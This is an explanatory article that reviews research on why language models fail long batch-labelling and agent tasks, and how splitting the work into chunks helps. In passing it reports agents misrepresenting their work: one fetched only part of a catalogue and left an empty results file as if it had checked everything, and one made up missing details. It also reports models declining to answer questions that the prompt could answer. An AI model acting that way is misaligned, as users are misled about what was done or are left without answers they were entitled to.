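Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI applications, tested larger and newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In most of its experiments, it hid one sentence in a long text and asked the models a question about it. Accuracy fell faster with length when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in wording or meaning. Adding one misleading sentence on the same topic also lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. All 18 models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays.

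In another test, the models answered 306 questions about past conversations, using either the full chat history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did clearly better with the short version, even with reasoning turned on. The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they often declined to answer when given the full history. One output stated that the necessary dates were missing, although they were in the prompt.

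These results show that long inputs also hurt the performance of large models, but they do not isolate the effect of length as well as tests that pad the prompt with blank spaces, because a model given 113,000 tokens of chat history also has to search through it and ignore similar conversations. Chroma does not establish why performance drops. It also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that shorter, better-selected prompts work best, although it has released its code so that others can repeat the tests.

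### Position effects

In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that models often missed information in the middle of a long input but found it near the beginning or end, an effect they called "lost in the middle". This effect seems to have weakened for simple retrieval. Chroma hid a sentence at 11 positions in the input and found no notable difference between them.

Position still matters a great deal in tasks that involve every item. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, gave 15 models batches of 2,000 easy items with two possible labels and asked which label was more common. The more common label always applied to 1,100 items and the other to 900. The researchers changed only the order of the items.

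Most models did best when the items with the more common label came first, and over half did worst when those items were in the middle. Among models that usually gave a valid answer, accuracy differed by 40 to about 90 percentage points between the best and worst orders. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, had a gap of 40 points.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they often fail because they don't evaluate every item. The prompt told them to, but most of the reasoning mentioned fewer than a quarter of the items. The researchers read 222 pieces of reasoning that had led to wrong answers, and 72% mainly covered items from the start of the list, typically stopping within the first 200. When the reasoning mentioned every item, 29 of 30 answers were correct. Written reasoning may not reflect everything a model does internally, but this pattern fits the errors well.

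This is consistent with the earlier finding that shuffling a batch hardly changes the success rate, because a random order spreads both labels evenly. A model that judged only the first 200 items of a shuffled batch would still name the more common label about 92% of the time. If the 900 items with the other label came first, it would always be wrong. Qwen3-4B-Instruct came close to this extreme in two of the tasks. Its accuracy was 100% when the more common label came first and almost zero when it came in the middle or last.

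Real data is often sorted, for instance by date, product or star rating, so a user who asks only for an overall verdict should shuffle the rows first. Asking for a numbered label on every row, as in the running example, makes this shortcut much easier to notice.

### Why padding mattered in some tests and not in others

Padding hardly changed the success rate in the batches of Chen and colleagues, while blank spaces cost the two small open models tested by Du and colleagues up to 48 points. The two experiments differ in several ways:

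| | Chen and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12 open or cheaper closed models, mostly from 2025 and 2026 | two small open models and three larger closed ones, from 2024 or early 2025 |
| Task | judge 2 to 1,000 easy items and report a total | solve one problem |
| Padding | about 190 tokens of filler in each item | one block of up to 30,000 tokens |
| Change in length | about 2.4 times | from a short problem to 30,000 tokens |
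| Effect | small | large for the small models, mixed for the larger ones |

The size of the models probably explains part of the disagreement, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 also coped fairly well with blank spaces.

The starting length matters too. Much of the damage in Du and colleagues' essay tests occurred within the first 7,000 tokens. In Chen and colleagues' tests, padding lengthened a batch of 20 average items from about 2,700 tokens to 6,500, which is still fairly short. A batch of 200 was already about 27,000 tokens before padding. If length does most of its harm early and the effect then levels off, making an already long batch 2.4 times longer would reveal little. At 1,000 items, the success rate was also already too low to fall much further.

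The masking result suggests that distance alone can hurt a model, but the researchers could mask tokens only in the two small open models, and there is no comparable test of a large recent one. No one seems to have run the experiment that would settle the matter for batches. It would keep, say, 50 reviews the same, add between zero and several hundred thousand blank tokens, and score every label on current models.

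For now, the most plausible explanation is that prompt length weakens instructions somewhat and the number of items weakens them more. Splitting a batch of reviews reduces both in each prompt.

### The number of rules

A short prompt can also be hard to follow if it contains many rules. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced the IFScale benchmark to measure this. The model has to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 exact keywords, each counting as one rule. With 500 keywords, the best of the 20 models included 68% of them.

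The strongest reasoning models followed the rules almost perfectly up to about 150 rules and then got worse. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, while GPT-4o dropped quickly even with few rules. With more rules, models increasingly left required words out instead of using a variant such as "accountable" for "accountability". Models followed rules early in the list more often than later ones. This difference peaked at around 150 to 200 rules and shrank once the models were missing words throughout the list.

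Newer models do far better. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) repeated the test but expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words, because current models were scoring 100% with 500 rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro started omitting words at about 750 rules and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.

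The failures also changed. At very high counts, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with an apology, and Claude's safety filter blocked some prompts because of the words in them. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems, and its results come from a modest number of runs, including 56 calls to DeepSeek and 92 to GPT-5.5, but the improvement is too large for noise to explain.

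This is encouraging for large batches, because including 5,000 separate words in one answer requires keeping track of them all. But copying a word takes no judgment and the model can use the words in any order, whereas labelling 1,000 reviews means reading each one, judging it and attaching the label to the right number.

Rules can also interfere with each other. Anand and Chattaraj's study of stacked instructions found that a single choice often broke several rules at once. In one case, GPT-5-mini received eight rules and correctly returned valid JSON, which made it impossible to add a plain summary line, a short title or a section heading, or to write everything in lower case. Of the 231 pairs of rules they tested, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy together. About 12% of the other pairs failed more often than the rules' individual failure rates would predict, although their reported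 confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6% suggests a somewhat lower figure.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote each set of rules as an organised checklist showing which rule had priority in a conflict. For sets of 8 to 20 rules, the share of rules followed rose 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the checklists. They made no clear difference for Sonnet itself.

These prompts were short, so attention dilution and distance are unlikely causes. This is a reason to keep the output format simple in the running example, since also asking for JSON, a one-line explanation and a closing summary would add conflicts that splitting the batch can't remove.

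### Remedies that keep a single prompt

When a model stops following an instruction, the simplest remedy is to repeat it. Robinette and colleagues tested this and five other strategies on VerIFY, their benchmark of conversations with 10, 25 or 50 turns. Each conversation begins with a rule that a program can check, such as answering in bullet points or never using a certain word. They inserted one answer that broke the rule, then tested whether the model followed the rule five turns later. The table shows how often it did, averaged over the three lengths.

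| Strategy | What it does after an answer breaks the rule | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 56.7% | 46.4% |
| Reinstruct | repeats the rule in the next user turn | 63.3% | 77.6% |
| Teach | explains the mistake and repeats the rule | 63.1% | 77.0% |
| Rewrite and replace | replaces the bad answer with a corrected one | 63.6% | 52.4% |
| Summarize | replaces the conversation with a summary, followed by the rule | 61.0% | 79.4% |
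| Combine | explains the mistake, shows a corrected answer and repeats the rule | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Instruction-guided attention | changes the model to give the rule a fixed share of attention | 41.0% | 83.1% |

Each repetition of the rule added about 30 tokens, and repeating it worked nearly as well as any other method. It helped most with rules about style. After 50 turns, Gemma 2 27B followed only 1.5% of these without reminders and 87.7% with them. The paper's reported improvement of "up to 79%" is the relative gain from 46.4% to 83.1%, or about 37 percentage points.

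Instruction-guided attention counters dilution directly. It calculates attention to the instruction and to the rest of the text separately, then mixes the two results in a fixed 60:40 ratio, whatever the input length. This gave the best result on the larger model and the worst on the smaller one, which often failed to give a proper answer. Similarly, Xiang found that boosting attention to the instruction made models follow it more often but also repeat it in their answers. Users of closed models cannot change how attention is calculated.

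VerIFY is only a rough guide to large batches. Its longest conversations average less than 5,000 tokens, and the models are old. The bad answer that triggers a reminder also makes more bad answers likely, since models tend to continue patterns in their earlier output. A batch prompt has no turns between reviews, but a user can repeat the instruction after every hundred reviews. In the dilution formula with a lead of 10, ten copies of an instruction token would together receive 62% of the attention, compared with 14% for one copy. Repeating the instruction would make the prompt only about 1% longer, so it is worth trying, though the real gain is unknown.

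Reminders are less likely to stop a model from skipping rows. In their study of item order, Chen and colleagues tried three other prompts on three models. One stressed that the model must process every item, another also suggested working through the items in groups and adding up the counts, and the last had the model write its own instructions first. None improved accuracy consistently, and accuracy still varied widely with item order. When the prompt suggested working in groups, the models still received all 2,000 items at once, and nothing outside the model made sure that they finished one group before starting the next.

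## Why long outputs drift, stop early or lose their place

A model that labels a thousand reviews, one per line, adds about 8,000 tokens to its own input as it writes. Line 412 depends on the instruction, the reviews and the 411 lines before it, which are the nearest text and all have the same form. This usually helps, because every correct line shows the format again. But a mistake in line 40 also becomes part of the input for the 960 lines that follow. Long answers can therefore go wrong for reasons that have little to do with attention dilution in the prompt.

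### Following the pattern instead of the instruction

Language models are trained to continue text, so they are very good at picking up patterns. Some of their attention heads match the current passage to a similar earlier one and make the model more likely to repeat what followed it. When the pattern conflicts with the instruction, the model is pulled towards the pattern, an effect called induction pressure.

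In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) measured how well 13 models keep following an instruction when earlier answers in the conversation violate it. Each test conversation began with an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then inserted 1 to 50 questions with prewritten assistant answers, all of them "EU", before asking the model a new question. They tested 12 numbers of planted answers, with 35 sets of questions for each.

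Five of the instructions asked for a fixed phrase, whatever the question. Eight asked for a fuller response, such as a Russian translation after planted French translations, or JavaScript code after planted Python. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged across the different numbers of planted answers.

| Model | Fixed phrases | Fuller tasks |
|---|---|---|
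| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 models | 27% | 43% |

Very few planted answers were often enough to override the instruction. With fixed phrases, most models followed it half the time or less after three planted answers. With fuller tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 reached that point at 22 and GPT-5.2 at 43. The averages probably overstate how well models follow instructions in long outputs, since seven of the 12 conversation lengths had 11 planted answers or fewer.

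More capable models were not reliably better at resisting. With fixed phrases, compliance did not correlate significantly with scores on a test of hard science questions or a standard instruction-following test. Two older Llama models did best, and Camassa and Shiller could not establish why.

The content of the instruction also affected whether some models followed it. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to write "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" 87% of the time, but instructions to write the opposite only 6% of the time. A request to label reviews is neutral, so its content probably doesn't make models more likely to follow it.

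Reasoning made the two models tested with it much more likely to follow the instruction. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in 64% of trials with fixed phrases and 92% with fuller tasks. The paper gives its fixed-phrase rate without reasoning as 10% in one place and 17% in another. Hermes-4's rate rose from 2% to 68% with fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% with fuller tasks.

Even so, both models failed about a third of the trials with fixed phrases. In one case, the user asked for Russian, but Hermes-4's reasoning used the planted French translations to infer that the user must have meant French. In another, the reasoning correctly reached "USA", but the final answer was "EU".

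When the instruction explained that some of the assistant's answers would be prewritten, five of six models followed it more often, with Gemma-3 12B improving by 40 percentage points. Llama 3.3 dropped from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute this drop to noise in a smaller sample, but chance does not convincingly explain a drop this large.

### Why one-word labels are fragile

Unlike repeating a fixed phrase, fuller tasks require the model to read the question and give varied answers. Camassa and Shiller tested three models on tasks with only one of these features to find out which one helps.

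In the classification task, the models had to label each question "science" or "humanities" and write only that word. The planted answers all said "economics", which fitted none of the questions. In the other tasks, the models had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random animal after planted answers about geography, or about geography after planted answers about animals.

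| Task | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase ("USA") | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| One-word classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Facts about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Facts about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Fuller tasks, average | 38% | 57% | 70% |

One-word classification was almost as fragile as repeating a fixed phrase. The three models' average of 43% comes mostly from Llama 3.3. Gemma-3 was down to half or less after three planted answers, and GPT-5.2 after two. Having to read each question protected these two models only a little, and writing varied sentences protected them much more. The varied answers were also longer, so length may explain part of the difference.

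This is the most worrying result for batch labelling, because the lines in the running example are almost as short and uniform as these answers.

But applying the result to batches is an inference, because the researchers planted every wrong answer and models may treat their own text differently. The planted answers were also separate turns in a conversation, all wrong in the same way. In a real batch, most labels are right and they change from review to review, so there is usually no single word to copy, and the pattern in the earlier lines mostly supports the instruction.

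Induction pressure seems most likely to cause trouble where the output becomes uniform. If a file is sorted by star rating, the model may write "positive" 400 times before it reaches the first complaint, which is another reason to shuffle sorted rows. The format may drift too, because once one line reads "Review 412 - mostly negative, I would say", the next lines may copy its style.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

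A model's own errors can also make further errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this effect self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models had near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers also scored each turn separately, checking only whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, so a wrong total carried over from earlier did not count as a new error. Accuracy still fell as the conversation went on, which means the error rate per turn was rising.

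To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. In the smaller models, accuracy was lower than at the start even when the whole history was correct, which suggests that the length of the conversation lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose.

Larger model size mostly removed the effect of length, but not the effect of earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but all three got worse when it contained mistakes.

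With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, weakens its tendency to continue the text. Hermes-4's failures in the "USA" test suggest that reasoning does not protect every model completely.

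Asking models to check their earlier work helped much less. Gemma 3 models told to verify the running total before each turn did better at first, but the extra text used up their context windows and accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Showing the model only its most recent turns did help, because it left fewer old mistakes in its context. The model can do without the older turns because the next total depends only on the previous one. A review's label doesn't depend on earlier labels at all, which is one reason to start each chunk in a fresh context.

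Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. They judged that self-conditioning might be involved in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test of general assistance), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). They caution that these judgments are subjective.

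For labelling, the size of the effect probably depends on how common errors already are. One wrong label among 400 correct ones should do little harm because it is a tiny share of the history. A stretch of sarcastic reviews that the model mostly mislabels could do more harm. Self-conditioning may also explain the clusters of errors Chen and colleagues found in Grok 4 Fast's answers.

### Stopping before the end

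Some answers in Chen and colleagues' larger batches stopped after the first few items. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gives similar examples from agents, which must decide how much information to look at before they finish.

Their benchmark has 15 office tasks, such as finding products that are low in stock or compiling a timetable of exams. The request stays the same while the researchers enlarge the data behind it, increasing the necessary reading from about 8,000 tokens to 256,000. A run succeeds only if the final files and records are correct. The table gives the percentage success rates of five of the seven models.

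| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Part of this drop occurred because the software discarded the oldest text when a conversation outgrew a model's context window. This affected Claude, with a window of 200,000 tokens, and DeepSeek, with 130,000. Such truncation is unlikely to explain much of the decline in GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, whose windows were much larger than their average conversations.

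One agent had to list all products in an online shop that met certain criteria. It fetched only the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no matches and stopped. It left the results file empty, as though it had checked the whole catalogue.

In another task, the agent compiled exams from the announcements on a course website and ignored the announcements sent by email. Other failures happened after the agent had found the right information. One agent read a vibration value of 1.61 from a machine's sensor and later wrote it down as 2.46, which turned a normal reading into a false alarm. Another changed the column names in a table, although its instructions were to keep them and it had opened the file that contained them.

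The agents did not read proportionally more as the data grew. Between 96,000 and 256,000 tokens, the necessary reading increased by 167%, but the text that GPT-5.2 retrieved with its tools increased by only 27%, to about 125,000 tokens. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 skipped the rest, since an agent can sometimes filter data with code instead of reading it. But the models that retrieved more text tended to succeed more often.

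An agent that never opens the second page of a catalogue treats part of the data as if it were all of it. A model given 1,000 reviews makes a similar mistake, even though all of them are in its prompt. In the study of item order described earlier, models also tended to reason about the first 200 of 2,000 items and then answer for the whole list.

### Managing the context

Zeng and colleagues compared six ways to reduce the burden of a long context. They ran each method 75 times with 128,000 tokens of necessary reading. The last three columns show success rates in percent.

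| Method | What it does | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | keeps the full conversation | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Tool-result clearing | deletes half of the accumulated tool output when the context gets long | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Thinking-block clearing | keeps only the latest piece of reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Context compaction | replaces the history with a summary | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
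| Context awareness | tells the model how much room is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Memory tool | lets the model save notes in files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Programmatic tool calling | lets the model write code that uses the tools and returns only the result | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

With 75 runs, one extra success adds 1.3 percentage points, so many of these differences amount to only two or three runs. Deleting or summarising old text made little difference overall. Telling the model how much room was left seems to have helped Gemini 3 Flash and harmed DeepSeek. Only programmatic tool calling clearly helped all three models, adding seven to ten successes out of 75.

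The shop example shows why. With programmatic tool calling, a model can write a loop that fetches 100 products at a time until none are left. Ordinary code then controls when the work ends, so it cannot stop after the first page as if that were the whole catalogue. Sentiment is harder to judge with simple code, but a program can still keep count of the reviews and pass them to the model in chunks.

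Letting the model divide up the work is less reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 34.0% of runs on its own and 49.3% with Anthropic's version of programmatic tool calling, but only 26.7% in Anthropic's general agent software, which let it delegate work to copies of itself. In some tasks, it started many copies without the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself and made up some of the missing details.

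### Losing the place

A model can also continue to the end but answer the wrong items. *RIFT* (Jaffe, Reicin and Choi, 2026) tested this with questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, rewritten in ordinary question form. Six open models received the questions one at a time, then in prompts of 10 to 300. They had to return only the answers, separated by commas.

After each question, the prompt stated which one to answer next. In half the prompts, this was the next question in the list. In the other half, the order jumped ahead by a fixed number of questions and wrapped around at the end. With ten questions and jumps of three, the order would be 1, 4, 7, 10, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8. The researchers chose the jumps so that each question came up exactly once.

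| Model | One at a time | In sequence, average | In sequence, median | In jumps, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8% | 55.1% | 76.3% | 13.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3% | 17.8% | 0% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 80.5% | 51.9% | 68.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 75.3% | 40.0% | 31.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.1% | 34.4% | 24.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 55.7% | 27.2% | 14.1% | 1.8% |

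Even on sequential prompts, accuracy was far lower than on single questions, and it was already dropping at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. Scores also varied widely between prompts. gpt-oss-120b got at least 76% of the answers right on half of the sequential prompts, but very low scores on others pulled its average down to 55%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b got no answers right on at least half of the sequential prompts.

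Lack of knowledge does not explain most of this. Between 33% and 60% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, would have been correct for a different question in the same prompt. In sequential prompts, the model typically skipped a question, repeated one or moved the answers by one position, which left many later answers true but in the wrong place.

Such slips can be very costly even when they are rare. Suppose a model judges every review correctly but loses its place once per thousand lines on average. In a batch of 1,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one slip, and on average about 37% of the lines come after the first one. If half of those lines happen to have the right label anyway, about 18% of all labels are wrong. (Later slips could make this better or worse.)

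The test was harder than the running example in some respects. The answers were not numbered, so the models had nothing in their output to match to the questions. The prompt also told them never to analyse the task or second-guess themselves. Although Jaffe and colleagues excluded questions whose correct answers contained commas, a model that wrote "Paris, France" could still have added an extra item to the list. Numbering each line should help the model keep its place, but the study did not test this.

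In the prompts with jumps, nearly all the correct answers were among the first 20 or so. After that, models with reasoning often returned to earlier questions, lost track of which ones they had answered and wrongly concluded that they were finished. Some gave an empty or incoherent answer. In one case, gpt-oss-20b concluded in its reasoning that the task was impossible and answered "Unable to comply."

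Few people would ask for labels in such an odd order, but some common requests also make the model jump between rows, such as listing the negative reviews first or grouping the results by product. It is safer to have the model label the rows in their original order and then sort them with an ordinary program.

### Running out of room

An output can also end because it reaches its length limit. Jaffe and colleagues allowed 81,920 tokens for at most 300 answers, or at least 273 tokens per answer. Chen and colleagues' cap of 20,000 tokens was much tighter for large batches. The table shows how many tokens remain under that cap if each output line takes eight tokens.

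| Rows | Tokens available per row | Tokens left after writing all the lines |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 18,400 |
| 500 | 40 | 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 12,000 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 4,000 |

With 2,000 rows, whether the answer fits depends on its format. JSON needs quotation marks and other punctuation, which could easily bring a line to 12 tokens. The full answer would then need 24,000 tokens, and the cap would cut it off after about 1,670 rows. A program usually can't read JSON that breaks off partway, so the model would fail even if it had labelled every row up to that point correctly.

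Chen and colleagues have no separate category for answers cut off by the cap, so some of their parsing errors may be cut-off answers. Retrying would rarely have helped, because the same prompt would usually produce an answer of similar length.

But the cap cannot explain the whole collapse, because the main experiment asked only for a total, which takes few tokens. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast never gave an unreadable answer in that experiment, yet both succeeded less than 20% of the time with 2,000 items.

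GPT-5 gave an invalid answer in only 1.8% of its runs, or about seven out of 385. Those 385 runs included 35 with 2,000 items. Even if all seven invalid answers came from those 35 runs, more than 20 of the 35 must have produced a readable but wrong total.

Reasoning also normally counts towards the output limit. In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and asked for the sum of the numbers assigned to them. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 failed with more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

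At ten tokens per word, working through 2,176 words would take almost 22,000 tokens, which is more than Chen and colleagues allowed. A tight limit can therefore rule out the item-by-item work that a large batch needs. But in their tests GPT-5 mostly gave readable but wrong totals rather than running out of tokens, so it may have skipped or misjudged items.

In the running example, 20 tokens of reasoning about each review would lengthen the output from 8,000 tokens to 28,000, so the limit should be comfortably above 28,000. Most model providers report whether an answer ended by itself or hit the limit. Saving that with each answer shows whether a missing row calls for a higher limit or a different repair.

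## How splitting the work into chunks helps, and where it cannot

The label for review 412 does not depend on the other 999 reviews, so a program can split the batch into chunks, send each chunk to the model separately and combine the labels. This weakens most of the causes of instruction collapse. Chunking works less well, or gives wrong results, when the rows depend on each other.

### The procedure

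Chunked execution has five steps:

1. Give every row an identifier, such as a number from 1 to 1,000.
2. Cut the list into chunks, always between rows.
3. Put the full instruction in every chunk's prompt.
4. Send each prompt as a new call, without any earlier chunks or answers.
5. Merge the answers by identifier with an ordinary program.

In simplified code, with chunks of 50:

```
labels = {}
for first in 1, 51, 101, ..., 951:
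    chunk = reviews first to first + 49
    answer = new_call(instruction + chunk)
    for number, label in answer:
        labels[number] = label
```

In the running example, chunking splits the work into 20 calls. Each prompt has 6,950 tokens instead of 136,150, and each answer has about 400 tokens instead of 8,000. Repeating the instruction adds 2,850 tokens in total, or about 2%.

Row numbers should continue from one chunk to the next. If every chunk started again at 1, the second chunk's labels would overwrite the first's unless the program corrected the numbers.

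The new call in step 4 is easy to overlook. Someone who instead pastes 50 reviews at a time into the same chat rebuilds the long prompt. By the twentieth message, the context holds all 1,000 reviews and 950 labels.

### What the steps fix

The table compares one prompt of 1,000 reviews with one of the 20 smaller prompts. The first row uses the attention formula from earlier, with a lead of 10, and the last row uses the earlier example of a model that loses its place once per thousand lines.

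| | 1,000 reviews in one prompt | 50 reviews per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one instruction token | 14% | 76% |
| Distance from the instruction to the last line | 144,000 tokens | 7,200 tokens |
| Earlier lines that can mislead the model | up to 999 | up to 49 |
| Rows lost if the model stops after one line | 999 | 49 |
| Labels wrong because the model lost its place | about 18% | about 1.2% |

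Cutting the list shortens both the input and the output, which reduces dilution, distance and the risk of hitting the output limit. Repeating the instruction with each chunk makes every prompt complete. Starting each chunk in a fresh context stops mistakes from spreading between chunks. If the model slips into a different format in chunk 3, it doesn't see that output when it processes chunk 4.

Induction pressure remains within each chunk, because 50 lines are more than enough to set a pattern, so shuffling sorted rows is still worthwhile.

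Merging by identifier cannot fix a label that the model attached to the wrong number, but splitting the list confines such errors to one chunk.

Chunking does not prevent mistakes that the model would make on a single review. Suppose it labels each review correctly 99.9% of the time, whatever the size of the batch. A chunk of 50 is then perfect 95% of the time, but all 20 chunks are perfect only 37% of the time, as often as one batch of 1,000. Splitting the work improves the labels only if the model makes fewer mistakes per row in smaller batches.

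### Three sources of loss

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a way to think about when splitting helps. In their system, a worker is a model call that processes one chunk, and a manager is another call that combines the workers' results. They compare the system's final score with the score of a perfect answer and define the loss as the negative logarithm of that ratio. The loss then splits into three parts:

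loss = task loss + aggregation loss + model loss

- *Task loss* is what remains if every worker returns the best possible result in the required format, and the best possible manager combines them. It measures what the split itself destroys.
- *Aggregation loss* is the further loss from using the actual manager, still with perfect results from the workers.
- *Model loss* is the further loss from the workers' actual mistakes.

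For example, suppose a perfect answer scores 1. With perfect worker results, the best manager would score 0.90 and the actual manager 0.81. With the workers' real results, the actual manager scores 0.648. The ratios between successive scores are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80. The losses are the negative logs of these ratios, 0.105, 0.105 and 0.223, which add up to 0.434, or −ln 0.648.

The three terms always add up correctly because the intermediate scores cancel. This breakdown sorts errors but does not predict their size. Xu and colleagues also point out that researchers cannot observe the terms directly, so their experiments rely on indirect signs, such as how scores change with chunk size.

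The framework still explains why labelling works well in chunks. Each label depends on only one review, so the task loss is zero. A program merges the labels by number without changing them, so there is no aggregation loss either. That leaves only model loss, which smaller chunks usually reduce.

### Does chunking always win on long inputs?

Xu and colleagues argue that a chunked system of weaker models will beat a single stronger model on any input beyond a certain length. Their proof needs two assumptions:

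- The single model's loss grows faster than linearly, meaning that loss divided by length increases without limit.
- The chunks have a fixed size, and each chunk adds at most a constant amount of loss, including the cost of combining the results.

Splitting an input of length T into chunks of length ℓ gives T/ℓ chunks. If each chunk adds at most c to the total loss, that loss is at most cT/ℓ, which grows linearly with T. The single model's loss grows faster than linearly, so beyond some length it stays above this bound.

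The first assumption is much stronger than it sounds. Because the loss is a logarithm, even linear growth in the loss means that the score falls exponentially. If a model gets each row right with the same probability p, it gets all n rows right with probability pⁿ, so its loss under strict scoring is −n ln p, which is linear in n. That is why chunking gained nothing in the 99.9% example. The assumption also cannot hold where guessing earns a fixed share of the points. With two equally common labels, guessing gets half of them right, so a model that does no worse than guessing never has a loss above −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

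The researchers' measurements give mixed support. They gave single models a long list and asked them either to look up the value attached to a key or to find a number by rank, such as the third-largest. If the loss were linear, it would double whenever the length doubled.

| Task and model | Accuracy at 32,000 tokens | At 64,000 | At 128,000 | Growth in loss over the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
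| Lookup, GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | none |
| Lookup, GPT-4o mini | 99% | 86% | 60% | 3.4 times |
| Lookup, Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 91% | 15% | 20 times |
| Number search, GPT-4o | 63% | 54% | 33% | 1.8 times |
| Number search, GPT-4o mini | 51% | 37% | 11% | 2.2 times |
| Number search, Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 39% | 9% | 2.6 times |

The two weaker models' losses grew faster than linearly at the end of the range. GPT-4o had no loss on lookup, and its loss on number search grew slightly slower than linearly. Much of that loss was already present at 1,000 tokens, but the part that came with length more than tripled. A few doublings also can't establish what happens on ever longer inputs.

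Labelling doesn't depend on this assumption. If the score is the share of correct labels, the merged score for 20 equal chunks is their average accuracy, and the same is true for any number of equal chunks. Chunking therefore raises the score whenever the model is more accurate on 50 reviews than on 1,000. For the models that lost three to four percentage points in Pipal and colleagues' largest batches, splitting could recover at most about that much.

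The second assumption can fail too. A manager that reads the results of every chunk gets a longer prompt as the input grows, and may eventually have the same problems that chunking was meant to solve. Merging the results in code avoids this.

### Six tasks at 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues then tested chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens on inputs of 128,000 tokens. A separate model, the planner, wrote the prompts for the workers and the manager. The table compares a single prompt with the chunk size that scored best on each task. Scores are out of 100, but the tasks use different measures, so they can be compared only within a row.

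| Task | GPT-4o mini, one prompt | GPT-4o mini, chunks | Llama 3.1 70B, one prompt | Llama 3.1 70B, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value | 60 | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| Number search | 11 | 55 | 9 | 57 |
| Open questions | 23 | 42 | 56 | 63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 31 | 48 | 23 | 46 |
| Summarising | 13 | 15 | 19 | 28 |
| Identifying a speaker | 19 | 18 | 18 | 17 |

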